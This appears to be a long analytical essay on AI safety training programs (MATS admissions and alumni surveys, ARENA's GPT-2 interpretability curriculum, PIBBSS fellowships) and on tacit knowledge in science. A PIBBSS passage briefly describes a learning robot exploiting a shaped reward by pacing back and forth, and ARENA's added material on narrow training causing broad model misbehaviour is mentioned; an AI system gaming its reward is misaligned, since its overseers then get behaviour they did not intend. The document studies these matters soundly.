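The most detailed source on admission is an unsigned analysis of application data from MATS (2026), dated May 10. Its text contradicts its tables in several places, so its conclusions need checking against the numbers.

About 2,200 people applied for the summer of 2026. They first described their background and motivation and chose broad research areas, and a language model screened out those who clearly fell short. A language model then scored the rest, and about 600 people advanced to the mentor stage, where they applied to particular mentors. The mentors ranked them, and MATS made about 120 offers and put about 63 people on a waiting list. About 5.5% of all applicants got an offer, as did about one in five of those who reached the mentor stage. The one-in-five figure is less certain, because MATS's companion analysis, *Do returning applicants do better than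 first-timers?*, counts 791 people at that stage in experimental research alone.

For experimental research, the score was

score = 0.50 × *R* + 0.35 × *T* + 0.15 × *S*

where *R* is research skill, *T* technical skill and *S* soft skills. Machine-learning engineering made up half of *T*, other software engineering 30% and mathematics 20%, so mathematics counted for only 0.35 × 0.20 = 7% of the total. The scoring also multiplied *R* by 1 if the applicant's research experience was directly relevant to the projects, by 0.85 if it was adjacent, and by 0.60 if it was distant. A physicist whose work counted as distant therefore needed a research rating two thirds higher than a machine-learning researcher's to get the same credit for it. MATS welcomes people without machine-learning experience, and its theory mentors look for other strengths. But in experimental research the formula favored applicants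 who had already moved part of the way into the field.

Kidd advises applicants to take an introductory course first, and perhaps another program such as ARENA, which teaches machine-learning engineering. Above all, he wants to see that an applicant has already produced something. One mentor, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, asks applicants to spend ten hours on a small research problem and present what they find. This is a lot of unpaid work for someone who may well be turned down, but it lets applicants find out whether they enjoy the research.

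Many MATS fellows are too young to be scientists changing fields, and the program is an early step in their first career. Kidd puts the median age at 27 and says about 20% have no bachelor's degree yet, while about 15% have a doctorate. In the first four phage courses, by contrast, 30 of the 47 students had doctorates and were active researchers.

Competition for places has increased. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* counts 878 completed applications for the winter of 2024–25 and 2,210 for the summer of 2026. Kidd once put the acceptance rate at about 15%, nearly three times the current rate. About a quarter of the 2026 applicants had applied before, and mentors ranked 15.2% of them, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. The analysis attributes most of this difference to the early stages of selection and plays down the mentors' part. Yet among applicants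 who reached the mentors in experimental research, mentors ranked 25.9% of returning applicants and 14.6% of first-time ones. Returning applicants may have improved since they first applied, or the weaker ones may not have reapplied.

### How well applications predict performance

Mentors rate their fellows during the program on skill in their area, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its aims. MATS's unsigned analysis, *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, concludes that the information in applications explains at most about 25% of the variation in these ratings. Its cohort figures are 8%, 34% and 26%, two of them above that limit, so "roughly a quarter, with wide variation" would be a fairer summary.

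Even these figures need adjusting, and in both directions. Each comes from only 55 to 67 fellows, and in a group that small, some features will seem to predict the ratings by luck. With *k* meaningless features and *n* people, the share of variation that a standard regression appears to explain is on average

*k* ÷ (*n* − 1)

The cohort with the 8% result had 57 fellows and apparently five features, so chance alone would give about 9%. The cohort with the 34% result had 67 fellows and apparently nine features, so chance alone would give about 14%.

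The other problem makes applications look less informative than they are. Only people who got in have ratings, and they resemble one another more than the whole pool of applicants does. If a score has a correlation of *ρ* with performance in the whole pool, and selection reduces the spread of scores to a fraction *u* of what it was, the correlation among those admitted is

*r* = *ρu* ÷ √(1 − *ρ*² + *ρ*²*u*²)

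If *ρ* = 0.7, the score explains 49% of the variation in the applicant pool. If selection then halves the spread of scores, the correlation among the fellows is *r* = 0.44, and the score explains only 19% of the variation among them. A weak correlation within MATS is therefore compatible with a selection process that separates strong applicants from weak ones fairly well.

The same caution applies to the finding about CodeSignal, a commercial coding test. A randomly chosen admitted applicant would have a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one 70% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% for an uninformative test. Among fellows, though, scores had almost no correlation with mentors' ratings in any of three cohorts. The analysis recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. This is reasonable, because the result was the same in all three cohorts and applicants spend time preparing.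 But the data do not show how people with very low scores would have done, since few of them were admitted.

A mentor who thinks well of a fellow tends to give high marks on all four scales, so the ratings mostly measure a general impression. The average rating stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts, although MATS changed its selection methods in that time. The fellows may have been equally good each time, or mentors may adjust their standards to the fellows they are mentoring.

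If applications predict performance poorly among the strongest candidates, many of the people MATS narrowly rejects are probably about as capable as those it narrowly accepts. That similarity would also make a controlled test possible.

### The 2024 survey

In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. Seventy-two people replied, a response rate of 46%. Of these, 49% had jobs or internships in alignment or in AI control, which aims to keep AI systems safe even if they are misaligned. Another 29% were doing alignment research independently. These two groups made up 78% of respondents, or 56 people.

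The response rate implies that there were about 157 alumni, of whom about 85 did not reply. The true share working on alignment could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the people who did not reply worked on it, to 90%, if all of them did. People who had left the field had less reason to answer, so the true figure was probably below 78%.

Of the alumni asked about their publications, 78% said the work possibly or probably would not have happened without MATS. The most common kind of publication was a post on LessWrong, an online forum where much alignment research first appears and where publishing is much easier than in a journal. When alumni rated the parts of the program, 82% called their peers the most valuable part or a significant one. The physicist Joaquin Luttinger had likewise observed at Les Houches in 1952 that students learned a great deal from one another. Mentorship got the same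 rating from 72% of alumni, and MATS found that the less valuable mentors were generally short of time or new to mentoring.

Some alumni described drawbacks. One thought they would have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old job, and another said that leaving for a while had slightly harmed their relationship with their doctoral supervisor. A third called the experience slightly negative overall and came away doubting that they belonged in the field.

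Fellows in the summer 2023 program also said what they might otherwise have done that summer, and could choose more than one answer. According to a summary reproduced by Longterm Wiki, 50% might have done independent research, 46% might have studied on their own, and 41% might have worked at a technology company. At least half were therefore already considering research, although doing it alone is often slower.

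### The 2025 survey and its table

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies, of which the unsigned analysis uses 106. Asked how the program had helped them, respondents mentioned research or technical skill 32 times, a stronger résumé 30 times, professional connections 24 times, a mentor's reference 21 times and individual support from staff 13 times, according to the table on the MATS alumni page. Yet the conclusion in the accompanying text is that connections and credentials dominate and that alumni named skill less often.

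Both readings have some basis. Skill is the most common single answer, but résumé, connections and references all concern getting known and trusted, and together they have 75 mentions against 32 for skill. That total may count some people more than once, since someone who got a job through their mentor could reasonably have ticked all three. Offering three options for reputation and one for skill also makes reputation more likely to come out ahead. The survey does show that many alumni valued MATS for helping them get hired as well as for what it taught them. The text is wrong to list connections first, because they come third.

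The employment columns are less usable. According to the text, 50% to 80% or more of respondents worked at AI safety organizations, but the table shows 83% to 100% in every cohort. Across all cohorts, the table shows about 95% of respondents at AI safety organizations and 81% at frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most advanced models, so at least 76% would have to be in both groups. Some overlap is natural, since a safety researcher at Anthropic could count as both, but this much is implausible because many alumni work at nonprofits or do independent research. Someone most likely miscoded the answers, and neither column is good evidence of where alumni work.

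### The claim that 80% work in AI safety

MATS's most common recruiting statistic is that about 80% of alumni work in AI safety or security, but its wording varies. In one announcement, MATS limits the claim to people who finished before 2025. In another, it refers to alumni in general, right after saying that it has supported 446 fellows. Kidd applies the figure to all 446 and describes their jobs as permanent, but then adds that some are independent researchers living on grants.

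The version limited to people who finished before 2025 is the most informative, because it excludes anyone who may still be in an extension. MATS doesn't explain in any of the announcements how it arrived at the number. In 2024 it said it was looking up where each alumnus worked, mostly from public information, which would avoid the problem of unanswered surveys. The figure is close to the 78% from the 2024 survey, so it is at least plausible.

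It is unclear how much MATS influenced its alumni's choice of career, since it looks for applicants who are strongly motivated to pursue a career in AI safety, and most of them could be expected to do so. Individual cases can be more persuasive. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, says that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". He has first-hand knowledge of the events, but he has also been a mentor in the program.

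### Fellowships run by AI companies

AI companies now compete with MATS for the same people. Anthropic started its fellowship as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people. The program now lasts four months, and Anthropic says more than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025, including people from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity. More than 65% have published work from the fellowship. OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot fellowship in April that runs from September 14, 2026, to February 5, 2027.

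The companies can pay more than MATS. Anthropic offered $3,850 a week for its cohorts starting in May and July 2026, or $46,200 over twelve weeks, about three times the MATS stipend for that summer. MATS's free housing and meals make up part of the difference. A company fellowship also gives the employer months to watch a possible recruit at work, and over 35% of Anthropic's past fellows took full-time safety jobs there. MATS offers a wider choice of mentors, including academics, nonprofit researchers and government staff, and its fellows do not become anyone's employees.

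The programs also overlap, since Anthropic's researchers mentor at MATS. In one study, AI agents found $4.6 million worth of exploitable flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. Kidd describes the study as a MATS paper written with Anthropic, and Anthropic lists what appears to be the same study among its own fellows' achievements. Adding up the programs' publications would count such work twice.

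### Does MATS also speed up AI development?

Critics of programs like MATS object that they supply staff and ideas for building more capable AI, which could make the danger arrive sooner. Some alumni do work on AI capabilities, though only one of 72 respondents (1.4%) reported doing so in the 2024 survey. MATS first published a figure of 7%, then corrected it because the count included people who had finished the program too late for the survey or had answered after the data for the statistics were complete. Including two late replies from eligible alumni would raise the corrected figure to 3 in 74 (4.1%).

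Kidd defended the program against such criticism in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (2023). A common argument for the program is that safety has far fewer researchers than capabilities, so each new one matters more. If 20,000 people worked on capabilities and 2,000 on safety, a program that sent 10 people into capabilities and 90 into safety would enlarge capabilities research by 0.05% and safety research by 4.5%. In the 2024 survey, alumni in alignment outnumbered those in capabilities by 56 to 1, or by at least 18 to 1 counting late replies. On a simple count of people, MATS does net harm only if one extra capabilities researcher does more harm than that many safety researchers do good.

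The harder part of the objection is that safety research can itself make AI more capable, which a count of people doesn't measure. Kidd accepts this and told The Cognitive Revolution that "all safety work is capabilities work". His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it to produce the kind those people prefer. Researchers developed it partly to make models follow human intentions, but it also made chatbots useful enough to sell and helped set off the present boom. Kidd is undecided whether that work sped up AI unnecessarily. He thinks others would soon have found the method, and that the safety field was then too small to do much with an extra year or two.

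He replies more broadly that commercial pressure will lead someone to build very powerful AI anyway, so making it cheaper to build safely is worth some acceleration. People who think governments could still stop or slow development have less reason to accept that trade. MATS's case for growing quickly also depends on how soon such AI arrives. In the discussion of Kidd's 2023 post, MATS conceded that growing the field rapidly is risky and that slower, more careful research would be prudent if there were plenty of time, but it expected there to be little.

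## ARENA and PIBBSS

ARENA is a course in London that teaches the programming used in alignment research. Ryan Kidd suggests it to people who hope to enter MATS. PIBBSS is a research residency like MATS, but it recruits biologists, physicists, philosophers and social scientists on the theory that what they already know is needed for alignment.

### From Berkeley to London

In January 2022 Redwood Research, an alignment organization in Berkeley, California, held a three-week machine learning bootcamp. It had planned for about 20 people, and 28 took part, according to Redwood's *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley*. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood designed the curriculum with Ned Ruggeri, a co-founder of the programming school App Academy. For the second bootcamp, that August, Redwood warned applicants to expect about eight hours a day of pair programming, in which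 two people work on the same code, usually one typing while the other checks. Redwood has no plans for a third bootcamp.

ARENA, short for Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, took over much of this material. *ARENA 2.0* (McDougall and O'Rourke, 2023) describes a curriculum that combined Redwood's exercises with a deep-learning course by Jacob Hilton and feedback from ARENA's first students. The 2023 course lasted six weeks, including four days on training models across many processors. Students gave those four days a median rating of 5 out of 10 for structure. The organizers moved the most important pieces into other units and dropped the rest.

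The course now lasts five weeks. The optional first week covers how to build and train a neural network. The second covers interpretability and transformers, the design behind current language models. In the third, participants train programs by reward, and in the fourth they build evaluations of language models. They spend the last week on a project of their own or on reproducing a published result.

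In the summer of 2026, 571 people applied to ARENA and 26 finished. It gives the number of offers as 30 in one place and 35 in another, so it accepted roughly one applicant in 16 to 19. Twelve of the 26 had a doctorate or were working toward one, in subjects that included particle physics, neuroscience and epidemiology. But eight were already doing AI safety work or fellowships when they arrived, so they had already made most of the switch to the field. ARENA covers travel, housing and meals but pays no stipend.

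Much of the money comes from one funder, Open Philanthropy. Its *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) records a grant of £817,200, or about $1 million. If that paid for the fifth, sixth and seventh courses, which had 84 participants in total, it came to about $12,000 per participant, close to what a student without aid pays for a summer course at Woods Hole.

### Taking a small language model apart

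A typical day at ARENA runs from ten to six, according to *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, a post by a former participant and teaching assistant who now works at MATS. After a morning lecture, participants work through exercises in pairs and call over a teaching assistant when they get stuck. Every evening they fill in a two-minute form, and software uses the answers to pair people who work well together.

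Early in the course they build their own copy of GPT-2, a language model from 2019 that is tiny by current standards. The model represents each word as a long list of numbers and updates the lists in twelve layers. Each layer contains twelve attention heads, the parts that move information from one word to another. A head computes a relevance score *s* for each word it can draw on and turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

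*w*ᵢ = e^(*s*ᵢ) ÷ (e^(*s*₁) + e^(*s*₂) + … + e^(*s*ₙ))

If three words score 4, 2 and 0, the first gets 87% of the weight and the second 12%, so the head copies mostly from the first. Participants code this calculation themselves as an exercise, and automatic tests show within seconds whether their code is right.

Participants can then investigate which of the trained model's 144 heads carry out a simple task. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 usually continues with "Mary". The model assigns a score to every possible next word, and participants subtract the score for "John" from the score for "Mary". A difference of 3.5 means that "Mary" is about 33 (e^3.5) times as likely as "John".

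Next they change the second "John" to "Mary", so that the right answer becomes "John" and the difference turns negative. They run the model on this altered sentence, but replace the output of one head with the output it had on the original sentence. If the head matters, the answer shifts back toward "Mary". The share of the original answer that the head restores is

(*D*(replaced) − *D*(altered)) ÷ (*D*(original) − *D*(altered))

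where *D* is the difference in scores. If *D* is 3.5 for the original sentence and −3.5 for the altered one, and replacing one head raises it to −0.7, that head restores 2.8 ÷ 7 = 40%.

After repeating this for every head, participants find that a small number account for most of the model's performance on the task. Some detect that "John" occurs twice. Others pass this on to heads in later layers, which copy the remaining name. Researchers at Redwood and elsewhere worked out this circuit in 2022, and one of them, Arthur Conmy, spoke to ARENA's class in June 2026. The researchers also found that if an experimenter switches off the heads that copy the name, other heads partly take over. This can mislead beginners, because removing a head may change little even though the model normally relies on it.

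GPT-2 is a model system for these students, as phage T4 was at Cold Spring Harbor. It is small and freely available, and the instructors know what a correct experiment should find. The class still has to move quickly, and some participants in 2026 got through only about half of the interpretability material. Around ten of the 26 criticized the morning lectures, mostly for their pace.

### What participants reported

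ARENA surveys each class before the first day and on the last day. The table gives participants' average ratings of their own skill out of 10, before and after the course, for the autumn 2025, winter 2026 and summer 2026 classes. The figures come from the summaries of the three reports and sometimes differ by a few tenths from those in the main text.

| | Sept.–Oct. 2025 | Jan.–Feb. 2026 | May–June 2026 |
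|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 27 | 29 | 26 |
| Interpretability | 3.7 to 6.1 | 3.7 to 7.0 | 3.7 to 6.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.2 to 5.8 | 4.0 to 7.0 | 3.0 to 6.0 |
| Evaluating models | 4.2 to 7.0 | 4.5 to 7.9 | 3.7 to 7.3 |
| Estimated weeks to learn it alone | 10.8 | 9.4 | 9.6 |

The gains in self-rated confidence are large and consistent. Some participants in 2025 said they hadn't known how much they were missing when they filled in the first form, which would make the true gain larger than the table suggests. But people may also rate themselves generously after five enjoyable weeks on a course. In 2023 McDougall and O'Rourke wanted to grade final projects on qualities such as originality and depth of understanding, which would have been a better test. The recent reports still rely mainly on self-ratings.

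The estimates of self-study time are also guesses, and they cover only the four taught weeks. The summer 2026 class thought they learned about 2.4 times as fast in those weeks as they could have on their own. One participant doubted that speed was what mattered, and said the course mainly "provided the structure and motivation for it to actually happen".

The surveys end on the last day of the course, so they don't cover what jobs people had some months later. In autumn 2025, four of the 27 had confirmed full-time work in AI safety starting within four months, though some may have been continuing jobs they already had. In winter 2026, four of the 29 were in hiring processes, one as a direct result of the course. In summer 2026, six of the 26 had confirmed jobs, but all six had their offers before the course began. ARENA calls the summer results "an exceptional return into the AI safety talent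 pool", which is too strong. The two people who had entered hiring processes because of the course are better evidence of its effect, though neither had a job yet.

In 2023 McDougall and O'Rourke planned to contact participants after about six months. ARENA's program lead, James Hindmarch, says in the discussion of *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* that ARENA has since looked at what happened to people close to the admission threshold. He says attending made a difference for them, but he cannot tell whether they benefited from new skills or from having ARENA on their résumés. ARENA has not published the data.

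### Teaching code that an AI system could write

In 2023 McDougall and O'Rourke called hands-on engineering experience a "massive bottleneck" for people starting in AI safety. AI agents can now write most of the code in ARENA's exercises, so it is less clear that a newcomer should spend a month learning to write it. Ryan Layer Lab's *What do I teach now?* (2026) describes the same problem in a university software course for scientists in fields from biochemistry to astrophysics. The teacher added a week on AI coding assistants in the autumn of 2025, but by the following March he no longer thought he could teach the course as he had.

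*A Proposal for a Better ARENA* argues for a similar change. ARENA's exercises are short and have one right answer, whereas a researcher has to choose an experiment, set up the computers and direct an AI agent that writes much of the code. The post suggests making the existing exercises a requirement for admission. Participants would start with a week on research engineering, including the use of coding agents, and then do four week-long research projects. Another former participant, who went on to MATS, agreed in the discussion that agents can handle most of the details in the exercises. This participant thought the hard parts of research are asking good questions and designing experiments, and that the exercises had not helped much with either.

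Hindmarch replied that week-long projects would probably teach more to people who already knew the material, but that few applicants would manage to learn it alone. He also expected beginners to need at least as much help with open projects as with exercises. Both points seem right. In a single week a team would have to learn the topic, fix its software and find a question, and even the month-long Santa Fe school has trouble getting beyond shallow projects.

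Writing some code by hand may also be worthwhile, even if an agent could do it faster. Students in 2023 complained about units that used ready-made software libraries because the libraries hid details they needed to understand, and a coding agent can hide even more. Someone who has built a transformer is more likely to notice when an agent's experiment has measured the wrong thing, although nobody has tested how much building that takes.

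So far ARENA has changed what it teaches more than how it teaches. In early 2026 it made its largest ever addition to the curriculum, including exercises on how narrow training can make a model misbehave more widely, on interpreting models that reason in words, and on AI agents that investigate other models. It also added material on AI control. That summer it added a hackathon, which gave participants a second chance to run a small project of their own. Lessons on working with coding agents remained one of participants' most frequent requests. ARENA kept broadly the same structure for its October and November 2026 course, and participants again built GPT-2 themselves.

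In surveys, participants' estimates of how long they would need to learn the interpretability unit on their own fell from 3.5 weeks in autumn 2025 to 2.4 in summer 2026, while their estimates for reinforcement learning stayed at 3.3 weeks. The drop may mean that AI tools are making the course easier to replace, but AI tutors should have lowered both estimates. It may instead reflect who was in the class.

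### Why PIBBSS recruits outsiders

PIBBSS stands for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems. The organization has shortened its name to Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt, but the fellowship is still called PIBBSS.

PIBBSS's organizers want to learn about advanced AI from intelligent behavior that scientists can already study in systems such as brains, evolving populations and markets. Researchers in those subjects have concepts and evidence that most machine-learning engineers lack, and they may notice problems the engineers have overlooked. The organizers also warn against taking the comparisons too far. For example, a developer can copy an AI model a thousand times and rerun it from the same starting point, which nobody can do with an animal. The organizers are skeptical of mixing disciplines for its own sake and want a specific reason to think each subject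 will help.

The first PIBBSS fellowship, in the summer of 2022, had 20 fellows and 14 mentors. About five fellows came from philosophy, four from physics and complex systems, four from neuroscience and cognitive science, and three from biology. The others were economists, a chemist and a computational social scientist. The fellows spent six weeks in a reading group on AI risk, then twelve weeks on a project with an alignment researcher, with retreats near Oxford and Prague.

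One of the projects that most pleased the organizers was about reward shaping in brains. A program that learns by trial and error improves slowly if its only reward comes at the end of a long task, so engineers add smaller rewards along the way. These can encourage the wrong behavior. A robot that earns a point for every step toward a door, and loses nothing for stepping back, can collect points forever by walking back and forth. Brains also need earlier rewards, because an animal that found nothing rewarding except having offspring would learn far too late what to eat. Sweet tastes are one such reward. They usually lead to useful food, though people's fondness for candy shows that they can mislead too. An account of how brains keep such rewards mostly reliable could help people who train AI systems.

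Another project applied the mathematics of dynamical systems to goals. A marble released anywhere inside a bowl ends up at the bottom, which mathematicians call an attractor. An animal looking for food also reaches much the same end from many starting points, and finds another way if something blocks its path. A researcher might therefore identify a system's goal from how it behaves after a disturbance, without relying on what it says about itself. But even the marble, which nobody thinks has a goal, passes a simple version of this test.

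The format has changed little. About 20 researchers were due to start a three-month fellowship in Cape Town in November 2026, the first held outside the northern summer. PIBBSS pays them $3,000 a month plus housing and flights, and mainly seeks people who have or nearly have a doctorate. Applicants don't need a project. They develop one during the interviews, when the organizers also match them with a mentor.

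### What failed, and where the fellows went

PIBBSS published a frank account of its first summer. The organizers judged that at least 6 to 10 of the 20 fellows had made interesting progress, but that too little of it reached other researchers before the summer ended. They partly blamed academic careers, which reward finished papers more than the quick forum posts that alignment researchers read. Other commitments also took up some fellows' time. Fellows with little research experience struggled and needed more structure. The program also attracted few people from subjects such as law and political theory.

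The organizers also failed to teach enough machine learning. Some fellows wanted to apply their knowledge to AI systems built with current methods, for example by using evolutionary biology to think about what a model learns in training, but the program had not taught them the technical concepts they needed. For the next summer, the organizers planned to teach more machine learning and to prefer applicants with some background in it for such projects.

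The organizers believed the fellowship had made a real difference to 12 of the 20 fellows, mostly people who had known little or nothing about alignment before. Some changed their research or took new jobs, but the organizers did not count how many and admitted it was too early to tell who would stay. Ten of the 14 mentors answered a survey, and eight thought the summer had been at least as good a use of their time as what they would have done otherwise.

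By 2026 PIBBSS had more than 73 alumni. It lists Anthropic, Google, the UK's AI Security Institute, Oxford and Harvard among the places they went, but does not say how many went to each. The list cannot show how many switched fields, because "academia" could include both a biologist who returned to a biology department and one who moved into alignment.

### Learning the field's tools or bringing one's own

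ARENA teaches newcomers the field's tools. A particle physicist and a software engineer do the same exercises, and only the final project leaves much room for physics. PIBBSS fellows bring tools from their own fields, but the first summer showed that these are often not enough. Szilard, too, needed the phage course before he could do experiments in biology.

The technical skills a PIBBSS fellow needs depend on the project. A philosopher who wants to define a goal can do a lot without training a model. By 2024, though, some of the fellowship's strongest work was in interpretability, the main subject of ARENA's second week. PIBBSS quotes a mentor who called one result "a 70th percentile paper", which is respectable for a newcomer but suggests no great advantage from an outside background. The organizers also found that more senior fellows produced more complete work. PrincInt now offers mathematicians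 a slower way into the field through two-year postdocs with the Fields Institute in Toronto, on subjects such as applying renormalization to neural networks.

Coding agents may help PIBBSS fellows more than ARENA's participants, because a biologist can now have an agent code an experiment that would once have required weeks of programming lessons. The biologist still has to interpret the result. If an agent switched off GPT-2's name-copying heads, a newcomer who saw little change might wrongly conclude that those heads did nothing. A geneticist might be less likely than a programmer to make that mistake, because disabling a gene often has little effect when another gene can do the same job.

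## Why some methods are learned in person

ARENA puts its exercises online, and any biologist could buy the Cold Spring Harbor cloning manual, yet people compete for places on courses that teach the same material. Some want contacts or a stronger résumé, and others may need to learn things that nobody has managed to write down.

### Knowing more than one can tell

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher, argued in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) that scientists rely on skills they cannot fully describe. He later summed up the idea as "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers toward that side. To stay up while leaning at an angle *θ* and moving at speed *v*, the cyclist has to follow a curve of radius

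*r* = *v*² ÷ (*g* × tan *θ*)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 5 meters per second and a lean of 5 degrees, the radius is about 29 meters. At twice the speed it is about 117 meters. Hardly any cyclists know this formula, and someone who learned it from a book would still fall off.

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins distinguished three kinds of tacit knowledge. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could say but don't, because they want to keep it secret, lack the space, or don't realize that the listener needs it. Somatic tacit knowledge is what the body learns, such as how to balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge comes only from living in a community. A cyclist in heavy traffic needs it to judge what local drivers are likely to do. In a review of the book, Taber (2013) explains that Collins places this knowledge in society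 as a whole, with individuals feeding on it like parasites.

A better manual can supply relational knowledge. Somatic knowledge takes practice, which a person may be able to do alone. Only collective knowledge strictly requires other people.

### The laser that nobody built from a paper

Collins's best-known evidence comes from the TEA laser, which sends electricity through carbon dioxide at atmospheric pressure. At that pressure, the current tends to collapse into a lightning-like arc, so builders make the pulse too short for an arc to form. A Canadian defense laboratory had one working in 1968 but could not announce it until 1970 because the work was classified. The laser was especially useful to Collins (1974) in *The TEA Set* because it either works or it doesn't, so he could tell whether a laboratory had really learned to build one.

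In the summer of 1971, the sociologist Harry Collins found seven British laboratories that had built TEA lasers or were trying to. He interviewed their scientists, and later those at five laboratories in North America. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, although several had tried. Every laboratory that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. He also heard of two attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and both had failed.

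Collins later gave Physics Today an example of what a visitor would notice. On a circuit diagram, a line joins a large capacitor to the top electrode. A scientist working from the diagram would naturally leave this heavy object on the bench and run a lead up to the electrode. Someone who had seen a working laser would build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to it. The difference matters because a longer lead has a higher inductance, *L*, which slows changes in current. When the capacitor starts to discharge at voltage *V*, the current rises at a rate of

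d*I*/d*t* = *V* ÷ *L*

Doubling the inductance halves the rate and makes the pulse too slow, so only one of the two lasers works, even though they have the same circuit diagram.

Written instructions could also make the job look harder than it was. One source laboratory described the shape of its electrodes with a set of equations and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that tried to do this could not overcome the difficulties. Another British group had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and an American group had used lengths of aluminum banister rail, and both kinds worked well.

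Some of this was ordinary secrecy. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory said that a published article contains enough to prove the work was done, "but never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. The failures therefore don't prove that the missing knowledge could not be written down. By 1974 a much more detailed article had appeared, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, and an American laboratory was trying to build a laser from it. Its staff still telephoned the scientists who wrote it first, to check the tolerances, and changed the electrode material as a result. The builders also did not fully understand their own lasers, which secrecy cannot explain. One told Collins that he had four theories of how his laser worked and that they contradicted one another.

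### How long a sapphire rings

A physicist who taps a crystal can measure how slowly the vibration dies away. The measure is called the quality factor, or *Q*. If the crystal vibrates *f* times a second, the size of the vibration after a time *t* is

*A*(*t*) = *A*(0) × e^(−π*ft* ÷ *Q*)

For about twenty years, a group at Moscow State University reported *Q* values of up to 400 million for sapphire at room temperature, while nobody in the West got above about 50 million. The small crystals in these experiments vibrated some 40,000 times a second. At that rate, a vibration takes 53 minutes to shrink to 37% of its original size with a *Q* of 400 million, compared with about 7 minutes with a *Q* of 50 million. Physicists cared because they wanted mirrors with a very high *Q* for the next gravitational-wave detectors.

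The experimenter hangs the crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it vibrating, and watches one end with a laser. Energy also escapes through the thread, the clamp and the remaining air, and the losses add up:

1 ÷ *Q*(measured) = 1 ÷ *Q*(crystal) + 1 ÷ *Q*(everything else)

If a crystal has a true *Q* of 400 million and an experimenter measures only 50 million, seven eighths of the lost energy is being lost outside the crystal. Mistakes nearly always make the result too low, so Western physicists had some reason to believe the Russian figure. But they could not tell whether the Russians had a better technique or just better crystals, and some doubted the result.

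Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, describes how a group in Glasgow learned to measure a high Q in sapphire through three week-long exchanges with Russian scientists. In the summer of 1998 the Scots visited Moscow, and soon afterwards a Russian whom Collins calls Checkhov worked in Glasgow, but neither visit produced a high Q. The Glasgow group then spent three weeks trying twenty different suspensions on a piece of sapphire that Checkhov had left behind, and reached only about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked his notebooks and replied that the piece was not as good as he had said. Such an answer might have ended the collaboration in another field, but the Scots had watched him work and still believed him. He returned in the summer of 1999 with another crystal, and after a week of long days they measured more than 100 million. A member of the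 Glasgow group soon repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

Much of what Checkhov taught them was already in print. The Moscow group had written in a book that it was important to have a film of fat, such as pork fat, where the thread touched the crystal, and a diagram in the book showed a very short thread. The Scots had used a different grease and long threads like those planned for full-size detectors. A reader could easily assume that the thread was drawn short just for convenience. Collins calls this kind of problem mismatched salience, in which the expert doesn't realize that a detail needs explaining and the learner doesn't know to ask about it.

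The right amount of grease was harder to put into words. Checkhov sometimes ran the silk thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Scots copied him and found that some people's skin worked much better than others', so they recorded in their notebook whose grease they had used. One of them could tell whether there was enough grease by looking at the band left on the crystal.

The leader of the Glasgow group thought patience was the main thing they had learned. They used to accept a value as the answer when several runs gave it, but Checkhov would go on making tiny changes for days. He also wasted less time on each run, because he had found that a poorer vacuum, which took half as long to reach, was good enough for everything except the final measurement.

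The case is strong evidence that visits help but weaker evidence that they are necessary, since in July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported that it had repeated the Russian result independently, using tungsten wire. Collins concludes that the deepest kind of tacit knowledge, which people can absorb only by long apprenticeship, probably played no part, because both groups already shared a scientific language. Most of what passed between them was relational or somatic. He suggested that papers report how many attempts an experiment took, so that readers would at least know how long to persist.

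### Nine ways to prepare a plasmid

Lasers and sapphires were unfamiliar to the people learning about them, but Kathleen Jordan and Michael Lynch, also sociologists, studied a routine procedure called the plasmid prep. It extracts plasmids, the DNA rings used in cloning, from bacteria. By the early 1990s it was so ordinary that senior scientists gave it to juniors as a chore, and suppliers sold kits for it. According to *The Plasmid Prep by Kathleen Jordan and Michael Lynch*, a newsletter's account of their 1992 study, the scientists all said the standard steps should work every time, but laboratories and individuals did them differently.

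A new postdoc called Edward asked nine colleagues to show him their technique and got nine versions, none of which matched the written one. Nobody could give him a convincing reason for the differences. He kept failing, then began to succeed, though he said, "I'm not doing things any differently." He thought he was succeeding because he had made all the mistakes.

In another laboratory, the head told everyone to follow a supplier's instructions exactly, and the results were good. It then turned out that one technician had been accidentally skipping two steps and getting superb results in two hours instead of three. The laboratory adopted the shortcut and kept teaching it after the technician left.

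Edward's experience suggests that practice matters even for a standard procedure with a kit. The technician's shortcut suggests a drawback of personal teaching, which is that people who learn by copying a colleague also copy steps that do nothing. One laboratory turned off the overhead lights whenever anyone worked with DNA, and others insisted on particular flasks. Newcomers cannot tell such habits from the ones that matter, and often their teachers cannot either.

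### Diagrams on paper

Theorists may also need to learn some things in person, though they work with symbols that anyone can print. Collins argued in 1974 that even algebra depends on unwritten rules. For example, a student has to know that *x* means the same in chalk as in ink, but may mean something else in the next problem.

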